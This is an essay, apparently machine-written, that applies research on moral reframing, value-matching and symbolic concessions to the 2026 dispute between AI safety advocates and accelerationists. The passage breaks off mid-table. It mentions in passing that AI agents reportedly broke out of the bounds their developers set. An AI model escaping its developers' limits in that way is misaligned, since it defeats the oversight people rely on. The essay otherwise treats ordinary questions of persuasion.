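# Arguing across the AI risk divide: moral reframing, value-matching and symbolic concessions

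## The dispute over AI and the two bodies of research applied to it

The dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) risk is about how fast companies should build more capable AI systems and who, if anyone, should have the power to slow them down. It moved from research circles into general politics after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for legal limits on their own work, and the President of the United States was refusing to set any.

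A safety advocate believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that companies or governments should slow, restrict or tightly control its development. An accelerationist believes that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, or that slowing it does more harm than good. People within each group disagree about a great deal.

Two lines of research, neither developed with AI in mind, suggest ways of arguing across a divide like this one. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg, the sociologist Robb Willer and others study arguments that appeal to the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's. The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and others study conflicts over things that people refuse to sell, and what happens when one side offers a symbolic gesture instead of money.

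### Safety advocates: a halt, pacing or regulation

Some safety advocates, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, want an international agreement to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Some people inside AI companies hold similar views. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), by November 2026 many employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic believed that the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and the public could go on using ChatGPT as before.

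Others want pacing, in which companies would go on building but there would be some way to slow all of them at once. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of July 2026, takes this position. It was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. The signatories say the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that if they succeed, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may then need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the technical and political tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not ask for a slowdown itself,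 which probably helps to explain how so many of them could sign. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow it.

A third group favours ordinary regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. Much of their case concerns market concentration and corporate surveillance, and would hold even if no AI system ever escaped human control. People who argue this way support many of the same bills as safety advocates but are not always safety advocates themselves. They also differ from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the one that oversees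 American securities brokers.

These groups criticise one another sharply. Anthropic says it builds frontier systems partly to show the industry that responsible practice is possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), answers that the company's standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its participation leads others to race. Anyone who bargains with "the safety side" therefore needs to know which group they are dealing with. A compromise that an advocate of pacing considers minor may look like surrender to someone who wants a halt.

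### Accelerationists: four different reasons for speed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an online movement in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members worry about AI catastrophe. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, a co-founder of e/acc, posted under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Adherents tend to treat the growth of intelligence and energy use as good in itself, or as a physical tendency that nobody could stop for long, and they trust markets more than any central authority to steer it.

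Techno-optimists reach a similar conclusion by appealing to human welfare. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children". In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, he called deaths that a blocked AI system could have prevented a form of murder. Like safety advocates, he argues from the prevention of suffering.

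Open-source defenders want developers to remain free to publish their models, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. They fear that rules designed for a few giant companies would crush everyone else and leave those companies in charge. Many count as accelerationists because they think the proposed restrictions would do more harm than good, not because they particularly value speed. Safety advocates reply, as VandeHei and Allen note, that users can customise a downloaded model until it has few guardrails left.

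The most powerful group consists of officials who want American dominance. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump said in remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he has said the contest with China has no second place. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has shaped much of the administration's policy. He also defends small developers against costly rules, so he sometimes sides with the open-source defenders rather than the nationalists. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, calls the risks overblown. He has an obvious commercial interest in continued growth, but so do the executives who ask for limits.

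### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

In the summer of 2026 several companies reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken out of the bounds their developers set. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a live telephone call with Huang. Sacks said that companies frightened by their own models should slow down by themselves and stop asking for permission. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of the public alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic."

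The events of 29 September show how little the government was willing to concede. AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump promised at the launch of a government chatbot to "never stifle" a technology he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution. Later that day he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) announced an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

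The argument intensified again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei renewed his call with a list of proposals for Congress. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Sacks replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were using regulation to shut out small ones that could not absorb the fixed costs. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement since September.

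Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The accord is still not legally enforceable.

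However, legislation had become somewhat more likely. The Straits Times correspondent who reviewed the September quarrel saw little prospect of a significant law before a major incident. By the start of December, The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* (2026) reported that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had raised the odds. The later judgment deserves more weight because it takes the election into account, though the new Congress had yet to sit and Trump remained in office.

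### Moral foundations theory and its critics

Feinberg and Willer's research rests on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) lists the theory's five kinds of moral concern. Care is about preventing suffering, fairness is about equality and discrimination, loyalty is about putting one's own group first, authority is about respecting tradition and rank, and sanctity is about protecting what is pure or sacred. Researchers often add liberty, the objection to being dominated.

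Graham, Haidt and their colleagues built the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure these concerns. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they judge right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered or showed disrespect for authority. They also rate how far they agree with a series of moral statements. Averaging the answers gives each person a score on each foundation. In American surveys, liberals score higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Feinberg and Willer infer that each side argues from the values it feels most strongly, and so its arguments fail to persuade the other side or offend it.

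A serious weakness of the questionnaire is that its questions may not work the same way in different groups, and comparing two groups' averages makes sense only if they do. Statisticians call this property scalar invariance. With it, a religious and a secular person who have the same underlying concern for purity should give the same answers. If the two groups understand a question about purity differently, a gap between their averages may come from the wording. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in his lecture notes *The Argument and Some Objections*, concludes that attempts to demonstrate scalar invariance for the original questionnaire have "all or mostly failed". He also cites a 27-country study in which Iurino and Saucier found no support even for the division into five foundations.

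Butterfill concludes only that researchers do not know whether liberals and conservatives have different moral profiles, not that their profiles are the same. He also cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues, which found the expected pattern in general, although the links between politics and the care and fairness foundations were mostly small. Pooling many studies does not solve this problem if the studies share a flawed instrument.

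In his other objection, Butterfill accepts the questionnaire's results but asks whether they explain anything. If conservatives give roughly equal weight to harm and purity, as the published averages suggest, an argument that pollution injures people and an argument that it is disgusting should suit them equally well. Yet in a 2013 experiment, Feinberg and Willer found that the disgust argument made conservatives more favourable to environmental protection than the harm argument did. Butterfill leaves open why the technique seems to work.

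Feinberg and Willer's own review offers one possible answer. Wolsko and colleagues found that reframed environmental appeals persuaded conservatives largely because readers took them to come from a fellow conservative. If that is the main mechanism, the values in a message work by signaling that the speaker belongs to the reader's group, and the technique could work even if the theory is wrong about moral foundations. The speaker's identity would then matter a great deal, which is a problem for a safety advocate whom accelerationists already know and distrust.

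### Moral reframing, sacred values and symbolic concessions

Moral reframing means arguing for a position the audience would normally reject by appealing to moral values the audience already holds. In Feinberg and Willer's example, an advocate of same-sex marriage tells conservatives that gay Americans are proud and patriotic Americans, which conservatives find more appealing than an argument based on equal rights, a value that liberals stress. Value-matching is the broader practice of fitting an argument to the audience's values, moral or not, as when a car dealer talks to a thrifty customer about fuel costs.

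A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for material benefit, however large. It need not be religious. Most parents would refuse to sell a child at any price, and a buyer who doubled the offer would make them angrier. Psychologists call the exchange of a sacred value for a material benefit a taboo trade-off.

A symbolic concession gives up or acknowledges something that matters morally to one side without changing the material terms of a deal. For example, two sisters might disagree about how to divide their late mother's house, when one of them nursed the mother for years and feels that nobody noticed. If the other admits in front of the family that she did not do her share, the first may be able to accept the same division. Atran, Ginges and their colleagues looked for effects of this kind in much harder cases, including the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

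It is unclear whether anyone in the AI dispute holds a sacred value in this strict sense. Andreessen speaks of moral obligation and Gao of survival, but people can use such strong language about things they would trade.

### A dispute that does not follow party lines

Most studies of moral reframing compare liberals with conservatives, so a researcher who knows a participant's politics can guess which values to appeal to. Researchers can't rely on politics in this way for AI. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger samples in six states, five of them Republican-leaning. Asked for the word closest to their view of AI, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable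 for harms to children, and support for regulation was strong among both Trump-aligned and Harris-aligned voters.

The size of these majorities is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute has campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws and liability for harming children is easy to favour. The absence of a clear partisan split is more informative. Rodriguez likewise reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

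Republican politicians are divided over AI. Toscano and Stone tested the Republican senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works "against the working man", and 44% of voters agreed with it. Only 32% agreed with Andreessen's praise of AI as a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. Party matters more in Washington, where Democratic gains have made safety legislation more likely, than it seems to among voters. Party affiliation is also little help in understanding the people who do most of the arguing. An Anthropic researcher who wants a halt and an e/acc programmer may vote the same way and live in the same city, and the liberal and conservative profiles from the psychologists' surveys do not directly describe either of them.

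The other gap is that reframing experiments test persuasion rather than conversation. In a typical experiment, participants read a message and report their opinions, which researchers compare with those of people who read a different message. Nobody replies, so a participant can move toward the speaker's position while the speaker learns nothing about the participant's reasons and has no chance to reconsider their own view.

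An exchange also requires both sides to state the other's view accurately, say what would change their minds, and be open to changing them. It depends on finding cruxes, which are claims that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about them. The public argument between Amodei and Sacks fell well short of this. Sacks's complaint about fixed costs and Amodei's warning about the danger could both be right, so each could prove his point without giving the other any reason to change his mind.

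Techniques that shift opinions might also start an exchange between the two camps. A reframed argument might keep an accelerationist reading who would otherwise stop, and a symbolic concession might persuade a safety advocate that an opponent is worth talking to. But both techniques might only slightly shift the opinions of some bystanders and leave the two camps talking as they did before.

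## Finding out what the other side values

Moral reframing and symbolic concessions both depend on knowing what the audience values, which people often misjudge in opponents. A speaker can learn it from questionnaires, from the other side's writing, or by asking the person they want to persuade. In the AI dispute, the questionnaires mostly cover the safety side, but some accelerationists have published manifestos. The best experimental evidence for asking first comes from a campaign for abortion rights.

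### Surveys of safety researchers

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), surveyed other alignment researchers in April 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the answers of about 125 of them in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares these with the answers of about 250 effective altruists, each of whom spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so most, though not all, were safety advocates.

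Alignment researchers and effective altruists both filled in an updated Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Berg and colleagues scored on three factors instead of the usual five: compassion, traditionalism and liberty. Both groups scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism. Their liberty scores formed a rough bell curve, so an accelerationist can infer almost nothing about how much someone values liberty from the fact that they are an alignment researcher. Alignment researchers scored higher on liberty than effective altruists, and lower on compassion. When Berg and colleagues trained a program to predict each researcher's opinions from the psychological scores, the liberty score was the most useful one for predicting support for a pause. Presumably, researchers who prize liberty are warier of a pause, so an accelerationist looking for common ground with the safety side could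 start with them.

These figures come from volunteers whom Berg and colleagues recruited through posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. They gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. One reader suspected that the sample leaned towards junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about three quarters of the alignment researchers had done the work for more than a year and about 80% had funding for it, which only partly answers the objection. The survey also predates the agent breakouts of 2026, which may well have changed opinions about a pause, though probably not anyone's basic moral values.

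The most useful part of Berg and colleagues' survey for understanding the other camp compares people's own views with their predictions of what their community as a whole would say. Effective altruists rated global health, animal welfare and research into which causes deserve money as the most promising causes, but predicted that their community would put AI risk and other threats to human survival first. Their average rating for AI risk was 3.84 out of 5, and their average prediction was 4.43. About a quarter agreed that effective altruism should focus mainly on the long-term future, but they predicted that more than 40% would.

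Alignment researchers knew which lines of research their colleagues favoured, but they misjudged their colleagues' views on broader questions. They expected their colleagues to think that progress in AI capabilities and alignment was incompatible, but most thought the two were compatible. They also overestimated how many of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years.

Berg and colleagues noticed that the effective altruists' predictions were closer to where the large donors put their money than to what the members believed. If members judge the group by its most prominent people, outsiders will probably judge it less accurately, because they often see nobody else. It is therefore better to ask a member "What do you think?" than "What does your side think?"

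### Libertarians as a stand-in for accelerationists

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of accelerationists. The closest substitute is research on libertarians, whose hostility to state control many accelerationists share. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) studied 11,994 Americans who described themselves as libertarian on YourMorals.org, a website where visitors take psychological tests. In one analysis, Iyer and colleagues used a statistical procedure to sort 3,094 visitors into three groups by their answers to moral questions, then looked at each group's politics. The table shows average scores on a scale of 0 to 5.

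| Moral concern | Group of 2,003 (74% liberal) | Group of 737 (44% conservative) | Group of 354 (60% libertarian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.65 | 3.26 | 2.21 |
| Fairness | 3.67 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Loyalty | 2.09 | 3.15 | 1.70 |
| Authority | 2.01 | 3.35 | 1.56 |
| Sanctity | 1.32 | 3.15 | 0.65 |
| Liberty in how one lives | 3.95 | 3.41 | 4.67 |
| Economic liberty | 2.44 | 3.63 | 4.24 |

People in the mostly libertarian group scored lowest on all five original foundations and highest on both kinds of liberty. The procedure groups similar people, so it exaggerates the distance between the average libertarian and the average conservative, but Iyer and colleagues found the same general pattern when they used the labels people chose for themselves.

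On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), libertarians placed themselves at 6.10 on economic issues, slightly to the right of conservatives (5.93), but at 2.49 on social issues, much closer to liberals (1.66) than to conservatives (5.16). They also described themselves as relying more on reasoning and less on emotion than liberals or conservatives did, and as less attached to other people. A safety advocate might therefore do better with a libertarian by explaining who would control a powerful AI system than by describing its victims, though Iyer and colleagues did not test any arguments.

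Iyer and colleagues also cite a finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues that taboo trade-offs, such as buying and selling organs, outraged libertarians less than they outraged liberals, conservatives or socialists. Iyer and colleagues suggest an exception for violations of personal freedom, to which libertarians often react fiercely. If accelerationists resemble libertarians, a ban on building AI is the proposal most likely to conflict with something they hold sacred.

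Nobody asked these visitors about AI, and they took the tests between 2007 and 2011. Almost 80% of the libertarians were men, and the participants had chosen to visit the site, so Iyer and colleagues make no claim about how common any belief is among libertarians generally. The results are relevant to accelerationists who are libertarians, and an official who wants the government to beat China at AI probably isn't one.

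### What the camps' own texts show

A manifesto is evidence of which values its author wants people to associate with the cause. A reader can note what the author praises without argument, what they attack, and which objections they answer. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, praises free inquiry, merit, courage, adventure and national strength. He attacks central planning and bureaucracy, but also monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture. He argues that growth need not harm the environment and that capitalism is compatible with a welfare system, so he evidently expects readers who care about the environment and welfare.

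The moral foundations questionnaire leaves out much of this. Andreessen appeals to care when he claims that AI will save lives, and he appeals to liberty throughout the text. But ambition, greatness and the thrill of exploration are much of what he finds attractive about technology, and they are not among the foundations. Value-matching can use these values even though they are not obviously moral.

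The manifesto also shows which words to avoid. Andreessen lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society. A safety advocate who opens with any of these terms is using what Andreessen regards as an enemy slogan, whatever argument follows. He says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but goes on to describe the people who hold those ideas as resentful.

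Effective accelerationists' values are harder to identify. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the movement was surer of its opposition to AI safety and effective altruism than of what it wanted. The only definite commitment the article describes is to learning by doing. The movement's own statement of principles is more metaphysical. Commenters on the LessWrong post *What is up with e/acc* quote passages from it in which heavy regulation is bad because it suppresses variety.

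The next table sets out values that people in the different subgroups have stated, or that others have attributed to them.

| Subgroup | Main values | A few words | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-optimists | Saving lives, liberty, achievement | "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" | Andreessen, writing for his own side |
| Effective accelerationists | Growth of intelligence, trust in natural and market processes | "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" | The movement's principles, as a commenter on *What is up with e/acc* quotes them |
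| Open-source defenders | Liberty, fairness to small developers | "AI regulation is just a power grab" | A commenter describing the group on *What is up with e/acc* |
| Officials who want American dominance | National loyalty, winning | "Whoever wins AI, wins" | Donald Trump |
| Safety advocates inside AI companies | Survival, cooperation | "deadly race" | Leo Gao of OpenAI, in his comment on the July 2026 open letter |

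The rows differ in reliability. Andreessen's and Trump's rest on their own words, but the open-source defenders' row is someone else's summary. The commenter who wrote it counts the defenders as one camp within effective accelerationism. Another commenter places some people who fear corporate control of AI closer to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin promotes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people. Some who worry about corporate power want more people running their own models and also more government regulation of large companies, so an argument against regulation in general would alienate them.

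Although Andreessen wrote the manifesto himself, it is limited evidence of what he values, because his firm invests in technology companies and he wrote it to win converts. It also doesn't show which values he would keep if two conflicted, for example whether he would accept slower development if that broke up a monopoly.

The table also suggests that some of the disagreement is not about values. Andreessen and Gao both want to prevent deaths. One commenter on the post explains that many accelerationists see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin, because they think the chance of AI escaping control is tiny. Another says the real question about the movement is why so many people put that chance so low. When a safety advocate finds that an accelerationist is mainly worried about preventable deaths, an argument from care may get the accelerationist to listen, but it will not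 settle the dispute. They probably disagree about the size of the risk, or how much a delay would reduce it.

### Two errors about who the accelerationists are

Accelerationists are easily mistaken for American conservatives, because a Republican president is the most powerful opponent of restrictions on AI. A safety advocate who makes this mistake will appeal to tradition, authority and purity. But Andreessen says that techno-optimists are not necessarily on the right or the left, and he names "blind deference to tradition" as an enemy. He also calls technology universalist, open to people of any nationality, religion or sexuality. The libertarians in Iyer and colleagues' study, who scored low on loyalty, authority and sanctity, would be no more receptive to such an appeal.

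People who know accelerationists disagree about their politics. One commenter on *What is up with e/acc* sees effective accelerationism as a right-wing reaction against "woke" moralising, but also calls most of the movement apolitical. Another has met radical leftists who want AI to advance quickly, before today's powerful people can use it to entrench themselves. These are impressions, and nobody has counted how common each view is, so it is safest to treat support for fast AI development as weak evidence of a person's other politics. Officials are a partial exception, since Trump's language of winning appeals to national loyalty, and a safety advocate could reasonably start with that value.

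Accelerationists can make the same kind of mistake about the safety side by treating alignment researchers as typical progressives. About 55% of the alignment researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four respondents called themselves conservative. A large minority were neither, and many of them had political labels of their own. About 80% of the effective altruists were progressive, so the two groups need separate treatment even though outsiders often lump them together.

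The other error is to treat a camp's loudest member as typical of the camp. *What is up with e/acc* describes a documentary on AI that gave perhaps more screen time to Guillaume Verdon, the co-founder of e/acc, than to any other optimist. The post doubts that many people share his ideology, and reports that the three or so effective accelerationists its author had talked to each held unusual views of their own. A commenter added that e/acc's large meetings in London had stopped. Another thought that far more people simply consider the risk insignificant and want better medicine, economic growth and a stronger military soon.

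The post's explanation is plausible. Journalists need someone to oppose the safety advocates, and a founder with a strange philosophy is more interesting to viewers than an OpenAI employee who has heard about AI risk but never thought about it. If such employees are the more typical opponents, a safety advocate who has prepared a rebuttal to the idea that machines deserve to replace us will be answering something they never believed, and may offend them. But the post comes from a critic of e/acc on a forum full of critics, and several replies argue that the movement's views are common among people in technology who never use the name.

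### Asking the person first

A speaker talking to one person can ask what that person values. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which provides abortions and campaigns for access to them, has done this on doorsteps in Maine for years, using a method called deep canvassing. A deep canvasser holds a long conversation, listens without judging, and shares a personal story instead of reciting arguments.

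The Press Herald followed a group of volunteer canvassers in the summer of 2022, shortly after the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. They asked each voter for a rating from 0 (nobody should be able to get an abortion for any reason) to 10 (anyone should be able to for any reason), and for a second rating on whether states should be able to restrict or ban abortion. Then they asked how the voter had come to think that way, and canvasser and voter exchanged experiences. At the end, the canvassers asked for both ratings again.

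The group added moral reframing to this routine. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, explains in WABE's *A new way to talk about abortion?* that canvassers listen for the moral values a voter emphasises and work them into the story they tell. For example, a voter who keeps saying that people should run their own lives might hear about a friend who had to make a hard decision for herself. If the voter talks mostly about looking after family, the canvasser could tell the same story as one about a mother protecting the children she already had. The canvasser relies on what the voter has said instead of guessing their values from their party.

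Kalla, Levine and Broockman (2022), in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, tested the method in a preregistered field experiment with 52 canvassers and 1,034 voters. They report "large effects" on voters' interest in taking action, but only "some evidence" that their policy attitudes changed. An earlier study of long canvassing conversations had found no effect on attitudes to abortion, which makes it plausible that listening for values was what helped. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the studies may have differed in other ways.

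The gap between the two results matters for the AI dispute. When the Press Herald visited, Planned Parenthood was canvassing voters it expected to be in the middle of the scale or above. If the experiment drew on similar voters, the conversations may have done more to rouse people who half agreed than to convert opponents. A safety advocate talking to a committed accelerationist starts much further from agreement.

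Asking is also slow. On the morning the newspaper described, the volunteers knocked on 38 doors in two hours and talked to seven residents, and the change they celebrated was one woman's move from 7 to 8. That is a poor rate for winning an election, but it matters less in a dispute where a few hundred officials, executives and researchers have most of the influence and an hour with one of them could be worthwhile.

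A speaker who cannot hold a conversation with the audience can still ask them in advance which moral value matters most to them. In a preprint of June 2026, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues ran three experiments, with 3,455 participants in all, comparing climate messages that matched each participant's own top moral value with messages that matched the value researchers presume people of that ideology hold. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched the participant's actual top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about the climate. This gives someone writing about AI for a general audience more reason to appeal to care than to the supposed values of Republicans.

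The canvassers asked voters how they came to hold an opinion, which encourages people to share a memory and a reason. Most people would answer "What are your values?" with something respectable and vague. In the AI dispute, a safety advocate might ask what would go wrong if Congress required a licence to train the largest models. An accelerationist who replies that Google would write the rules is probably worried about fairness and concentrated power. One who replies that China would not need a licence is thinking about national strength, and someone whose father has Parkinson's disease might talk about a cure that comes too late. All three could oppose licensing, but the safety advocate would need a different argument for each.

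### Letting a member correct the description

Whichever method a speaker uses, they can check the result by writing down what the other person or camp believes and why, then showing the description to that person or a member of that camp. If the reader does not recognise the description, the speaker does not yet know enough to argue from the other side's values.

*What is up with e/acc* is a useful example because its author asked readers for corrections and got many. The post lists accelerationists' public claims, such as that AI will cure diseases and that technology has generally been good. One reader replied that the list left out the most important point, that people will die of those curable diseases in every year of delay. Another objected to the post's claim that some accelerationists think AI is safe because it will progress slowly, and asked for examples.

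A third reader, who is "pro-AI" but not part of e/acc, described a position the post had not considered. They could not rule out a catastrophe and thought safety research important, but were "deontologically committed to not banning tech", meaning they would oppose a ban whatever the consequences. Evidence of high risk would not persuade someone like this to support a ban, so a safety advocate who wanted their support would have to propose something else. The reader was more or less willing to accept required safety practices, but preferred voluntary means such as insurance. Their commitment sounds like a sacred value, though one strong phrase is not enough to establish that.

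A good description of the other side's values has to be one that its members accept, and it also has to explain why they reject the speaker's conclusion. Acceptance alone is too easy a test. Nearly any accelerationist would accept "wants technology to improve people's lives", but so would nearly any safety advocate. The post's author pointed out that everyone in AI safety already agreed with most of the listed claims, so those claims could not explain the disagreement. A description that meets both requirements is "believes that the chance of catastrophe is very small and that each year of delay costs many lives".

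Some evidence suggests that people can learn the skill. In *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that people reframed arguments more accurately after an educational programme called Perspectives. Even a trained speaker should check their description of a camp's values with several of its members, because each member knows their own reasons better than the camp's. If two members correct it in opposite directions, the speaker has two audiences and needs an argument for each.

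## Writing an argument from the other side's values

A speaker who knows what an opponent values still has to build an argument on those values, which means giving different reasons for the same conclusion.

### The procedure

The speaker first writes down exactly what they want the audience to support. If they want liberals to support high military spending, "The military matters" is too vague, because a liberal can agree with it and still vote for cuts. "Congress should not cut the military budget" is specific enough to accept or reject. A speaker who skips this step tends to soften the conclusion while looking for common ground, and may end up arguing for something the audience already believes.

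Next the speaker chooses a value that the audience holds. The speaker often needs to be more specific than the value's name. Feinberg and Willer point out in their review that liberals who talk about fairness tend to mean equality, while conservatives respond better to the idea that people should get out what they put in. In one experiment they cite, an appeal to equality made liberals more likely to give to a charity, and an appeal to proportional reward worked better on conservatives. For the military budget, the speaker might choose fairness in the sense of equality.

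The third step is to find a true premise that links the value to the conclusion, such as "the military gives poor recruits a way to achieve equal standing". This is usually the hardest step and the one an opponent will challenge. A liberal could accept that the military helps poor recruits and still ask whether college grants would help more of them for less money.

The speaker then removes appeals to their own values. In the military example, this means cutting the sentences about American greatness, however much the speaker likes them. Those sentences may irritate the audience, and Feinberg and Willer suggest that extra arguments can also obscure the one meant to persuade.

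Finally, an argument may fail because of who makes it. Feinberg and Willer expect that liberals would reject even a good fairness argument for the military if it came from Sean Hannity, a conservative broadcaster whom many of them detest. But the messenger need not be on the audience's side. In a 2019 study by Voelkel and Willer, conservatives supported a Democratic presidential candidate more when he talked about patriotism and tradition than when he talked about social justice. A speaker whom the audience already despises would probably do better to let someone else make the argument.

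### How seldom people reframe an argument unprompted

In 2015 the same two researchers reported six studies, the first two of which tested whether people reframe arguments unprompted. They asked 93 liberals who favoured same-sex marriage to write a few sentences to convince conservatives who opposed it. The writers knew that their arguments would be tested on real conservatives and that successful persuaders would enter a draw for $50. Coders who did not know the hypothesis then assessed the arguments using the five moral foundations.

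Only 9% of the liberals appealed to loyalty, authority or sanctity, on which conservatives score higher than liberals, while 74% appealed to care or fairness. In addition, 34% contradicted a conservative value, for example by telling readers that their religion should have no part in the law. In the second study, 84 conservatives who wanted English to be the official language of the United States wrote arguments for liberals. Of these, 8% appealed to a liberal value and 70% appealed to a conservative one.

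The writers might not have known what would work, or they might have known but disliked it. To find out, the researchers showed 171 liberals two ready-made arguments for same-sex marriage, one about equal rights and one about patriotism, and asked which would better persuade conservatives. They asked 105 conservatives a similar question about two arguments for military spending. Sixty-four percent of the liberals and 85% of the conservatives chose the reframed argument. Among those who chose it, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives said they would not send it.

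Most people can therefore recognise a reframed argument far more often than they write one, and only a minority refuse to use one. An easy approach for someone writing to the other camp in the AI dispute would be to draft two or three versions, each based on a different value, and ask colleagues which one an opponent would find most convincing. The colleagues could still choose wrongly, as 36% of the liberals did.

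Reframed arguments written by ordinary people also had mixed success. The researchers showed 364 liberals some of the arguments for official English that conservatives had written, and the few reframed ones were more persuasive than the rest. When they showed 339 conservatives arguments for same-sex marriage that liberals had written, the reframed ones were no more persuasive than the others.

### What the first experiments found

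*The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) began by looking at how people usually argue about the environment. Coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces from 0 to 6 on each moral foundation. Care scored highest in both. In the videos it averaged 3.66, while loyalty, the next highest, averaged 2.69. Conservatives may have seemed unmoved by environmental appeals partly because hardly any were written for them.

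The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people recruited through Craigslist. One group read about the damage people do to nature and the need to protect it, another read about how contaminated the environment had become and the need to clean it up, and a third read a history of neckties. Both environmental messages came with three photographs and ended with ways to help.

The more conservative participants who read the purity message scored 0.60 points higher on a measure of environmental concern than those who read the care message, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. The purity message also increased their reported belief in global warming. Liberals gave similar answers whichever text they read, so after the purity message the two groups were about equally concerned about the environment. Conservatives who read the purity message also reported more disgust,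 which statistically accounted for part of the effect.

The comparison has a flaw that matters for anyone copying the method, because the photographs with the purity message showed danger to human health more vividly. They showed smog over a city, a person drinking contaminated water and a forest full of rubbish, while those with the care message showed tree stumps, a dead reef and cracked earth. Conservatives may therefore have responded to the threat to people, which is a matter of care, as well as to the dirt.

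The "conservative" in these estimates was also only slightly right of center, at about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The researchers estimated the answers of someone one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) to the right of the average participant, who was fairly liberal at 3.06.

The last four studies in the 2015 paper tested the technique on other issues, and two of the studies used liberal audiences. The table gives the number of participants in each study and the estimated gain in support on a five-point scale.

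| Position | Audience | Reframed argument | Comparison text | Participants | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Fairness: health cover is a right | 258 | 0.38 |
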